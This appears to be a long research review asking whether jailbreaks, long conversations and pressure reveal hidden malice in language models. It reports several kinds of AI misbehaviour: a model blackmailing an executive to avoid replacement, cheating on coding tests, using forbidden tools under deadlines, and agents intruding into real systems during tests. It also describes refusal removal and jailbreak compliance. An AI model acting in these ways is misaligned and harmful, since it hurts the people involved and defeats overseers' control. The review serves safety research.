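The researchers then asked the models to think about safety before answering. The reward-trained Qwen's average harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible, so it had gone back to refusing. The reward-trained Llama's score fell only to 2.7. Kabir and Tiganj contrast these drops with what they call a negligible response in the models trained on harmful answers, but the contrast is clear only in Qwen. The Qwen trained on harmful answers changed little, from 4.8 to 4.1, while the Llama trained on them fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly further than the reward-trained Llama. By then the Llama trained on harmful answers could hardly do arithmetic, so its score may have fallen because its answers were muddled, not because it refused.

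In another test, the researchers restored the original strength of the refusal pattern inside an altered model while it processed a harmful request. This brought back much of the refusing in the models with refusal deleted, some of it in the reward-trained models, and essentially none in the models trained on harmful answers. The method is useful for diagnosis but impractical as a repair, since it requires running the original model on the same request.

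### Why equal compliance is weak evidence

Suppose three accountants approve the same fraudulent invoice. One no longer understands invoices, one gets a bonus for every approval, and one has lost the stamp for rejecting them. An investigator who saw only the signatures would have no grounds to conclude that the accountants had always wanted to defraud the company, because each would have signed without wanting to.

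The altered models pose the same problem. Harmful replies came from a model that had stopped recognizing harm, from one that recognized it and complied anyway, and from one that lacked the pattern it normally used to refuse. If such different conditions produce the same behavior, we can't tell from the behavior alone which condition a model is in, let alone identify a drive they share.

The three alterations produced the same behavior, as the mask account predicts, but Kabir and Tiganj chose these methods because each was known to make models comply. Similarly, if someone chose three drugs because each makes people insult their friends, the insults would not prove hidden contempt. Shared behavior would be stronger evidence if nobody had been trying to produce it. The models differed in skill, recognition of harm and response to reflection.

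Even compliance was less uniform on another pair of benchmarks, which also checked whether the harmful answers were valid. The reward-trained Llama complied with 81 percent of the requests and the Llama with refusal deleted with 78 percent, but the Llama trained on harmful answers complied with only 46 percent. It gave compliant and valid answers to just 31 percent of the requests.

The differences between the altered models don't disprove a shared hidden drive. A defender of the mask account could argue that each method of removing refusals damages the model differently but exposes the same drive. But compliance can't establish that such a drive exists, because the researchers asked for the harmful answers. Malice that nobody requested would be better evidence.

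### Malice that nobody requested

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained not to refuse with models trained on insecure code, which produces emergent misalignment. The models trained not to refuse complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment when asked harmless questions. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, but they praised Nazi ideology or recommended that AI enslave humans when asked ordinary questions.

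Removing models' refusals didn't release a malicious character, as it should have if refusals were holding one back. Malice appeared instead in models trained on insecure code, which had kept their refusals. Someone who believes in the mask could answer that a separate mask hides the malice, and that training on insecure code removes that mask while training against refusal doesn't. That is possible, but then a jailbroken model's harmful answers aren't evidence of underlying malice. Most people who point to jailbreaks treat them as such evidence.

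### What the reward-trained models leave to the mask account

The reward-trained models fit the mask account best. They could still do math, write code and recognize harm, so they were not confused. Their internal activity stayed closer to the original model's than that of the models trained on harmful answers, and differed mostly in the later layers. Kabir and Tiganj suggest that information about safety was still available but no longer reliably guided the models' behavior.

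Reward training on eight requests from a single category, such as deception or violence, was generally enough to make a model comply with requests across 16 categories, with an average harmfulness score of about 4.6. Training on privacy violations was the main exception. Eight requests can't teach a model how to commit 16 kinds of harm, so it must already have had the knowledge.

The researchers rewarded these models for breaking the rules, which could as easily have created a willingness to break them as revealed one that was already there. Similarly, the accountant with the bonus may have had no interest in fraud until the company started paying for signatures.

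The reward-trained models also agreed to things that had nothing to do with harm. They reported completing actions they had no means to perform. On a test that asked about things that don't exist, Llama went along with the false premise 16 percent of the time before the reward training and 97 percent afterward, and Qwen went from 61 to 99 percent. A habit of never turning down a request explains both these answers and the harmful compliance, whereas a secret wish to hurt people doesn't explain why a model would describe an imaginary thing as if it were real.

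That explanation is incomplete. Kabir and Tiganj gave the reward-trained models a little more training, rewarding them for admitting when they couldn't do something. Llama's rate of accepting false premises fell from 97 to 2 percent, and Qwen's from 99 to 79 percent. Harmful compliance barely changed in Qwen and fell only from 81 to 76 percent in Llama. If one habit of agreeing to everything had caused both problems, they should have diminished together. Harmful compliance may have persisted because it came from a real drive, or because the models had learned two separate habits and the extra training corrected only one.

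The mask account has more trouble explaining the model's response to reflection. A few sentences about safety moved the reward-trained Qwen from full compliance to refusal, with no change to its weights. Similarly, a warning stamped on drinkers' hands made them more cautious while they were still just as drunk. The model's instructions gave a much more explicit hint than the hand stamp, since they told it to consider whether a safe assistant should refuse. Still, if removing the refusals had released a drive they were holding back, a few sentences should not have overcome it so easily. This Qwen seems better described as disposed to comply when asked directly and to refuse when asked to reflect, which fits the conditional view.

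These results all come from two models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers in their weights), far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

### What else the deletion changes

Deleting a model's refusals tests the mask account only if the deletion removes refusal and changes nothing else. It looks like the cleanest test because it teaches the model nothing new.

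Different kinds of refusal seem to share a common core. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they correspond to different internal directions, but that removing one direction computed from a mixture of 11 kinds suppressed refusals broadly. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing only some components of the refusal pattern in Google's Gemma 2 reduced outright refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 75 percent. Most of the other replies were deflections, in which the model called the request dangerous or discussed its legality without giving the harmful content. The deflections might suggest that refusal had not been holding back an eagerness to help, but they may only mean that some of the refusal pattern was still working, since the more thorough deletion by Kabir and Tiganj did produce help.

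Removing a model's refusals also changes behavior unrelated to refusing. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, each in its original form and with its refusals removed, bet on whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over the following week. The original models never refused this task. Yet with identical information, the altered Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Gemma also became slightly less confident in its bets, while Qwen became more confident. Lifting a single restraint from both models would not obviously move their confidence in opposite directions. Both altered models came from the same publisher, so other ways of removing refusals may have different side effects.

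These side effects complicate an informal experiment in which Gemma 4 and a publicly available version with its refusals removed each talked to a copy of itself for up to 50 turns. When the opening message offered complete freedom, both versions tended to drift into the same kind of blissful farewells. Even so, a simple program that looked only at word choice correctly identified which version was talking about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

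The versions differed much more when the opening message invited them to scheme, deceive or harm. The original soon raised safety concerns, while the altered version discussed in detail how to take control from humans. But the altered version was following a suggestion, and a safety filter found harmful content mostly in the conversations that began with that invitation. If removing refusals had exposed a hidden drive to dominate, the drive should also have appeared when the model was free to talk about anything. The pattern fits the persona account, which holds that a model plays a villain when someone asks it to.

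The experimenter pointed out that the editing may have changed the model in ways unrelated to refusal, and that those changes, rather than the loss of refusals, may have altered the conversations. Fafuła's results make this a serious possibility, though they came from a smaller version of Gemma 4. One way to check would be to make edits of similar size that leave refusals intact and see whether the conversations change as much.

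### Writing as if drunk

*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) found that language models induced to write as if drunk generally complied with harmful requests more often and protected private information less well.

Shetty and colleagues claim to have modeled only the way drunk people write, not intoxication itself, although their result sounds like *in vino veritas*. Expectancy research needs placebos to separate the effect of believing one has drunk alcohol from the effect of the alcohol. A language model can't drink, so only what it has learned from human writing about drunkenness can affect it. In that writing, drunk people overshare, ignore rules and do things they would not do sober. In line with the script view, a model that imitates the style may well imitate the conduct too.

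The researchers also told models to act like someone completely sober but uninhibited. If drunk writing worked only by removing inhibition, this role should have worked about as well, but it generally had less effect. So did a role that called only for spelling and grammar mistakes. The combination of disinhibition and mistakes seems to matter, perhaps because together they make the writing more recognizably drunk.

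## Why safe behavior weakens in some long conversations

ChatGPT usually points people who say they are thinking about suicide to a hotline. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that after many messages, the chatbot might eventually give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards are more reliable in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

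A model's restraint may wear out over a long conversation, like that of a patient person who snaps at the end of a long day. Another explanation is *instruction decay*, in which the instructions at the start of a conversation lose influence as more text follows them. The conversation may also draw the model into a different character, which is called *persona drift*. Or, according to the mask account, the model had a harmful disposition from the start and eventually stopped concealing it.

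### Tired models

Literal fatigue is the easiest of these explanations to reject. Whatever ego depletion does to people, a conversation doesn't use up anything in a model. The model's weights stay fixed, and the original behavior returns as soon as a new conversation starts.

Models also behave worse when given long conversations in which they took no part. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers gave other models an excerpt ending with one of the user's messages and collected a single reply, which they never added to the conversation. When they included the 350 messages before the excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Fatigue from writing the earlier replies can't explain this increase, because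 the models hadn't written them.

The experiment also shows why a model shouldn't be judged by one alarming transcript. In the original conversations, 86.2 percent of the chatbots' replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's false belief. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, 50.3 percent of its replies did. The researchers had chosen excerpts that went badly, so a second attempt was likely to go better.

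A looser version of the fatigue explanation is that long texts make models worse at everything, as exhaustion does to people. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding up to 200,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) to short tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, but its refusal rate on harmful ones rose from about 5 to nearly 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast could no longer do even the harmless tasks, and its refusal rate fell steeply from about 80 percent. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

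Long texts can impair a model, but the impairment doesn't consistently make it less safe. Some of the extra refusals may have had nothing to do with safety, since a confused model may reply that it can't help. Random padding is very different from a conversation, so these results don't show what happens when the added text is meaningful.

### Following a persona through a conversation

Lu and colleagues tested the persona explanation by tracking models' positions along the Assistant Axis during conversations. This axis is the direction that separates a model's ordinary answers from those it gives while playing any of 275 roles. The models were Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

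The researchers computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting one average from another, which always produces some direction, whether or not it matters to the model. They had reason to expect this one to matter because they had already found a similar direction using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which data vary most. The main direction in that analysis had roles such as consultant and reviewer at one end and ghost and bard at the other, and the model's ordinary answers were close to the consultant end, which led the researchers to define the axis. The three models also arranged the roles along the main direction in nearly the same way, with correlations above 0.92. This suggests that the axis reflects how models organize characters and is not merely a product of the subtraction.

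The researchers then had three other models play users who wanted help with code, help with writing, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. Each tested model had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject with each simulated user. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations but drifted far from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which model played the user.

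Drift isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers asked Qwen and the other models to play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked them for something harmful, such as a strategy for a ransomware attack. The farther the first answer was from the default Assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful answers. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so an observer can't tell from distance alone which character a model has adopted.

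### Holding a model near the Assistant

If drift helps cause harmful replies, preventing it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues used a method called *activation capping*, which intervenes only when a model moves too far from the Assistant:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the Assistant Axis and *τ* for the limit. If *v* has a length of 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and higher values are closer to the Assistant. With a limit of 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged.

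The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked Qwen or Llama to play a character likely to cause harm. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which helped run the research program, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

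A jailbreak can work in one message, so this result doesn't directly explain long conversations. To examine those, the researchers replayed a few examples with the same user messages but capped the model's activations. In one, a simulated user had become convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real," while the capped model hedged and did not encourage the belief. In another, Llama without capping presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

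This evidence comes from a handful of conversations with simulated users, and none of the models was a leading system. It is still stronger evidence that drift contributes to harmful replies than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the drift and kept the user's words the same. A defender of the mask account could answer that capping only holds the mask in place. The capping results can't rule that out, but the defender would also have to explain why the mask slips during therapy conversations but not during coding.

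### The subject of the conversation

In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, 15 turns about a programming bug did much less damage than 15 turns about loneliness. If each turn used up some patience, or if length alone weakened the safeguards, the damage should have been about the same. The conversations were not matched for word count, but a small difference in length seems unlikely to explain why the subject mattered so much.

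The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual loss of control. The earlier conversation is still relevant, because users choose their words in response to it.

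In one example, a model recovered as it answered more questions, which an exhausted employee usually wouldn't do. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helped people trade on inside information, and Qwen began answering unethical requests. The user later asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobbyist should research investments, and Qwen moved back into the Assistant's range as it answered them. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts, although it had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests.

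The subject of a conversation can also affect how safely models respond to distressed users. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared conversations with delusional users to matched conversations with users who were distressed but not delusional. When models with downloadable weights validated what the user said, 73 to 81 percent of those replies were unsafe if the user was delusional, compared with 28 to 38 percent if the user was only distressed. The models could recognize the delusional users' distress when asked about it directly, but did not act on it in conversation.

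However, coding does not always keep a model in its usual persona. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from people working with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session at several points and asked the model in each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and number of turns. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled a standard assistant's.

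In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. A model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favorite programming language and explain why, which is harmless. Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models near the Assistant, but they measured activations while models were answering coding questions. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with questions that were often about the model itself, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

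The gap was already there at the first point the researchers measured in a session of 1,242 user turns, and it did not grow steadily. Text from shuffled or unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real session. Real work changed the answers more than filler did, but its length and exact order seem to have mattered little.

### Instructions that lose their hold

When a language model chooses each new word, it gives more weight to some earlier parts of the text than to others, a process called *attention*. A short instruction at the beginning may receive a smaller share of that attention after thousands of words have been added. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that models told to play a persona departed from it within eight rounds of conversation, and they proposed this shrinking share as a cause.

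Newer models still drift out of an assigned persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Judges rated the visible symptoms from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

Repeating the full instructions slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. The reminders worked mainly while they were recent. When the researchers repeated the full instructions on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the intervals that included a repetition and fell by 5.2 over those that didn't. (The second group includes the early decline, before any reminders, which makes the contrast look larger.)

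That supports instruction decay, but recency doesn't fully explain the decline. A custom instruction naming the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong slowed the decline by 87 percent, far more than repeating the original text did. The student's friend may also have drawn the model toward ordinary conversation, and telling the model what had gone wrong may have helped counteract this.

Instruction decay can't explain the therapy conversations, because Lu and colleagues gave their models no opening instructions. It also doesn't apply directly to refusals learned in post-training, which are stored in the weights rather than in the conversation text. It could still contribute to failures in products such as ChatGPT, to the extent that their safe behavior relies on written instructions as well as training.

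### Drift toward politeness

When a developer tells a model to be unpleasant, a long conversation can make it nicer. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told three models to be sarcastic and mocking, or cold and unemotional. They gave each model the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, covering entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. A judge model rated the replies on seven-point scales.

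| Change over 100 turns | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inappropriate communication, sarcastic persona** | −2.91 | −3.00 | −0.15 |
| **Empathic language, cold persona** | +0.82 | +0.63 | +0.48 |

The sarcastic versions of DeepSeek and GPT became much milder, though sarcastic Gemini barely changed. The cold versions of all three models became warmer. The users' messages were fixed in advance, so users' reactions to rudeness can't explain the softening. But the experiment used a sliding window for long conversations, which normally drops older messages, so the models may not have had access to all 100 turns at once.

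Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found a similar return to the default in seven models playing fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The models gradually lost their characters over more than 100 rounds, and lost them faster when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when users interviewed the character. At first, models playing a character refused harmful requests less often than ordinary models did, but they refused more often as the conversation went on. In the interviews, they also began refusing more harmless requests.

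These results count against the view that long conversations expose a hostility hidden by training. If that view were right, models with permission to mock people should have become crueler as the conversations went on, but two of the three became much politer. Someone could reply that the models are really polite and that the sarcasm hid this. That would fit these experiments, but it would also mean that the harmful replies in long therapy conversations don't show what the models are really like.

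The persona account is consistent with shifts in both directions. Requests for recipes and travel plans suggest an ordinary assistant, so they move a sarcastic character back toward the default persona, while intimate conversations suggest a companion and move the Assistant away from that default. The cold persona's growing warmth in a conversation about mental health is harder to classify, because it could be a return to the Assistant or the start of a drift toward a persona more like a friend.

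### Where long conversations end up

Some models repeatedly end up in the same kind of conversation from different starting points. Researchers call these conversations *attractor states*, borrowing a term for the states a physical system tends to settle into. In 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in Claude Opus 4. In more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of the model, philosophical discussion turned into expressions of gratitude and then into little more than symbols.

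In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies tended to resemble its own final replies on other subjects more than those of any other model. The pattern remained when they stopped assigning opposing sides, so it did not come only from arguing.

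When a model reaches the same endpoint on many subjects, that endpoint looks more like a disposition of the model than a reaction to one user. But Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each subject before comparing the replies, which removes much of the subject's influence. Their results therefore show that models differ from one another, but not that the subject is unimportant. The partner also mattered. In debates between different models, others shifted toward Claude Haiku's style, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily toward its partner's.

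A conversation can also end up somewhere the model had no hidden preference for. One suggested cause of the blissful conversations is that each copy answers the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. If every reply were 10 percent more effusive than the last, the effusiveness would grow almost sevenfold over 20 replies. A human user with a practical request, such as for a train timetable, would probably interrupt this escalation.

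*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's existing tendencies can return. The researchers steered three models toward one value while a simulated user argued for the same value or its opposite. Without steering, all three models favored protecting other people's interests over advancing one's own, and personal autonomy over security. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's original leaning often prevailed over ten turns. Some steering that seemed successful early on later faded or reversed.

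The revelation view predicts that a separately measured tendency will reappear under pressure, as this one did. But the researchers had already observed it in ordinary, unsteered conversations, so the pressure didn't uncover anything concealed. It would also be odd for a supposedly malicious model to hide a concern for other people's interests.

### Separating length from subject

The clearest way to distinguish the explanations is to vary a conversation's length and subject independently.

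| Explanation | Same subject, longer conversation | Same length, different subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint tires** | Safety falls | About equally safe |
| **Instructions lose weight** | Written instructions fade, but trained habits may not | About the same loss |
| **Persona shifts** | Depends on whether the messages keep pushing the same way | Large differences |
| **A concealed disposition emerges** | The same disposition becomes more visible | The same disposition appears in each |

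No published experiment seems to test all of this in ordinary conversations. Ding and colleagues came closest, because they compared real sessions with filler of equal length and took measurements at many points. Their results suggest that drift depends more on a conversation's content than on its length, but they studied mostly coding and a fairly harmless kind of drift.

Moore and colleagues found that length had some effect even after they accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and reduced efforts to discourage harm by about the same amount. But the added messages came from the same troubled conversations, so longer excerpts also contained more of the user's beliefs and more replies encouraging them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*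 (2026) has a similar limitation. Safe responses became less common as simulated users kept pursuing a harmful goal. The paper attributes this decline to sustained pressure and does not claim that length alone caused it.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a control that replaces a model's earlier replies with neutral text of exactly the same word count, so the conversation stays equally long but the model no longer sees what it said. If harmful behavior disappeared after this replacement, the model would probably have been following its own earlier example.

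A longer conversation also gives a model more warning signs, so it could become more careful. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to make better use of these signs. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that this training improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50 percent in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16 percent in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI ran these tests itself and designed them to be difficult, and the percentages don't show how often the model still failed. They do suggest that the decline is partly due to a gap in training, which developers can narrow.

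Someone with a transcript and access to the same model can run a small version of the missing experiment. If the eightieth reply was abusive, they can keep the first 79 exchanges and replace the last message with a request for a recipe. They can also send the original last message in a new conversation. Each version needs several runs because the model's replies vary by chance. If the abuse appears only when the original message follows the earlier exchanges, neither the conversation's length nor the final message alone explains it.

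## What models do under deadlines, threats and repeated failure

Many language models now work as *agents*, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can face a broken tool, an impatient manager or a plan to replace it. If it then breaks a rule it normally keeps, the pressure may have exposed an existing willingness to do harm, or it may only have weakened the rule's influence on that occasion.

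### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 5,874 scenarios involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources). In each scenario, the model had a task and two simulated tools meant to complete it. One tool worked, but the instructions warned against using it and described the damage it would do. The other was safe but always returned an error, and the researchers told the model that the error was not due to how it had used the tool.

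The model first had up to 12 turns without pressure. It then received up to 12 increasingly severe messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. Each scenario used one of six kinds of pressure: a deadline, financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to the model's future, offers of more influence, or hints that nobody was checking. The senders ranged from automated systems to top executives. The table shows how often some of the models used the harmful tool.

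| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The increase from the first column to the second looks like the effect of pressure, but the models under pressure also had more chances to misbehave. The first figure appears to cover only the opening round, while the second counts a harmful choice in any of 13 rounds. If GPT-4o had a 4.7 percent chance of using the harmful tool in every round, and pressure made no difference, it would use the tool at some point in

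1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 0.47

or 47 percent of scenarios, almost exactly what the researchers found. The same calculation gives only 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual rate, so pressure or repeated failure must have affected that model.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's harmful choices came immediately after a pressure message. This suggests the messages influenced its choices, but GPT-4o had given up on the task in about half of the rounds, and each new message got it working again. A polite request might have done the same. Comparing the results with those from twelve neutral messages would be a fairer test of whether the pressure had an effect.

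More than 99 percent of the time, the models answered no when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain their harmful choices. They most often justified using it by saying that the task had to get done. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but the effects of the six kinds of pressure also support this explanation. If a hidden drive for power or survival were responsible, offers of influence and threats of replacement should have increased harmful choices much more than deadlines did. All six kinds increased them, though models differed in which affected them most.

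### What a harmless name changes

The last column of the table shows results after the researchers gave the harmful tool a more innocent name. For example, they replaced a name that mentioned forcing an escalation of privileges with one that mentioned enabling "direct log access". The tool did the same thing, and the model received the same warning about it. For o4-mini, harmful choices rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

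This comparison is more convincing than the one between pressure and no pressure, because the models had the same number of rounds under both names. It shows that a cue can change what models do, much as a hand stamp changed what drinkers said they would do. An alarming name apparently reminds the model of the danger just as it chooses a tool, while a warning in its instructions is easier to ignore.

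Sehwag and colleagues describe their benchmark as a way to find "latent" inclinations toward misuse. If o4-mini has a single such inclination, it is hard to say whether its strength is 15.8 or 59.3 percent. Someone who accepts the mask account could treat the higher figure as the true one, but the lower figure, recorded with the alarming name, could equally reflect the model's true caution.

The researchers' formal definition of propensity avoids this problem because it is the rate of harmful choices in a specified context. They also assume that the models are trying to finish their tasks and are not malicious. They measured a disposition to use a forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing and someone demands results. Even without a hidden wish to do harm, that disposition is worrying in a system with access to real tools.

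### When the rules make the task impossible

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe an agent that had to get a traveler to Tokyo by nine in the morning without air travel. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, it also found no train that would arrive in time, but it told the user that no permitted route was available. The rule and the timetable were the same, so in this example the urgency seems to have made the difference.

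Across several kinds of tasks, GPT-4o followed 71 percent of rules under low pressure and 55 percent under high pressure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 69 to 47 percent. GPT-4o achieved its goal more often under high pressure (69 percent of the time, up from 61), while Gemini did so less often. Jiang and Tang take GPT-4o's result as evidence that capable agents trade safety for success. The result counts somewhat against the impairment account, but breaking a rule can make a task easier, so GPT-4o could have succeeded more often even if its skills were impaired.

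Pressure can also make a model more careful. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents working as auditors estimated a company's account balance before others pressed them to change it. Pressure from the partner in charge of the audit, from peers and from a reviewer at another firm shifted their estimates, while pressure from the client's finance chief seldom did. A career inducement made the agents less willing to revise their estimates, and they called it a threat to their independence. The persona account explains this result better than the idea that pressure simply wears down restraint. A conscientious auditor is supposed to resist a bribe, whereas weakened restraint should have made the agents easier to sway.

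### Steering a model toward desperation

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic examined what happens inside a model under this kind of pressure. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They found a direction for each emotion in the model's internal activations by subtracting averages, as with the Assistant Axis, and removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

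They then checked that the directions tracked meaning as well as emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

Anthropic's summary of the study, also called *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes two experiments on misconduct. In the first, an early, unreleased version of the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail 22 percent of the time across similar scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing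 "calm" raised the rate to 72 percent, and that steering the opposite way lowered it to zero. The released version of the model rarely uses blackmail.

The second experiment used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as a very short time limit for adding up a list of numbers. The "desperate" direction became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering toward "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it.

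When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", it cheated just as much, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Someone checking the transcript for signs of panic would have missed those cases.

### Whether steering uncovers a motive or creates one

The unsteered model already blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time, so it had a disposition to do so under this threat. Steering raised the rate by another 50 percentage points. The researchers steered the model by adding something to its activations, which is more like giving a person a drug that causes panic than like removing a restraint. If a person steals only after taking such a drug, the theft doesn't show that he wanted to steal beforehand.

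The "desperate" direction also became more active without steering, just as the model decided on blackmail. This offers the mask account some support, since steering may have strengthened a process that the threat had already started, but it doesn't show that the process was at work before the threat. The same direction was also active while the model read the executive's desperate emails, so it tracks whichever character the text is about. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the Assistant has a lasting emotional state in persistent neural activity, like a grudge that a person carries from one party to the next, though the model can look back at emotions earlier in the text.

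Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. The misdeed depended on which emotion the researchers added, which would be odd if steering only revealed a hidden motive. Weakening the "nervous" direction also increased blackmail, and this result looks most like lost restraint.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the study found anything like emotional motivation. They argue that the model has learned concepts of emotions, which affect its output the way any other feature of the context does. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes what a person is motivated to do, and they see no such changes in the model.

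They are right that the study doesn't establish that a model feels desperate. But their argument that the model's attention can't narrow relies partly on the fixed structure of its computation. The weight a model gives to earlier words still varies with its activations within that structure, so steering might narrow its attention. Researchers could test this by measuring whether a steered model gives less weight to its instructions and more to the threat.

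### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. In three of the incidents, the model had already failed against its assigned target or could no longer reach it.

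Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempts by the models to conceal their actions and no goals beyond the assigned task. These findings don't cover a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Testers there had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

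The most serious of the four incidents also involved Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the evidence was real. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but later concluded that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs.

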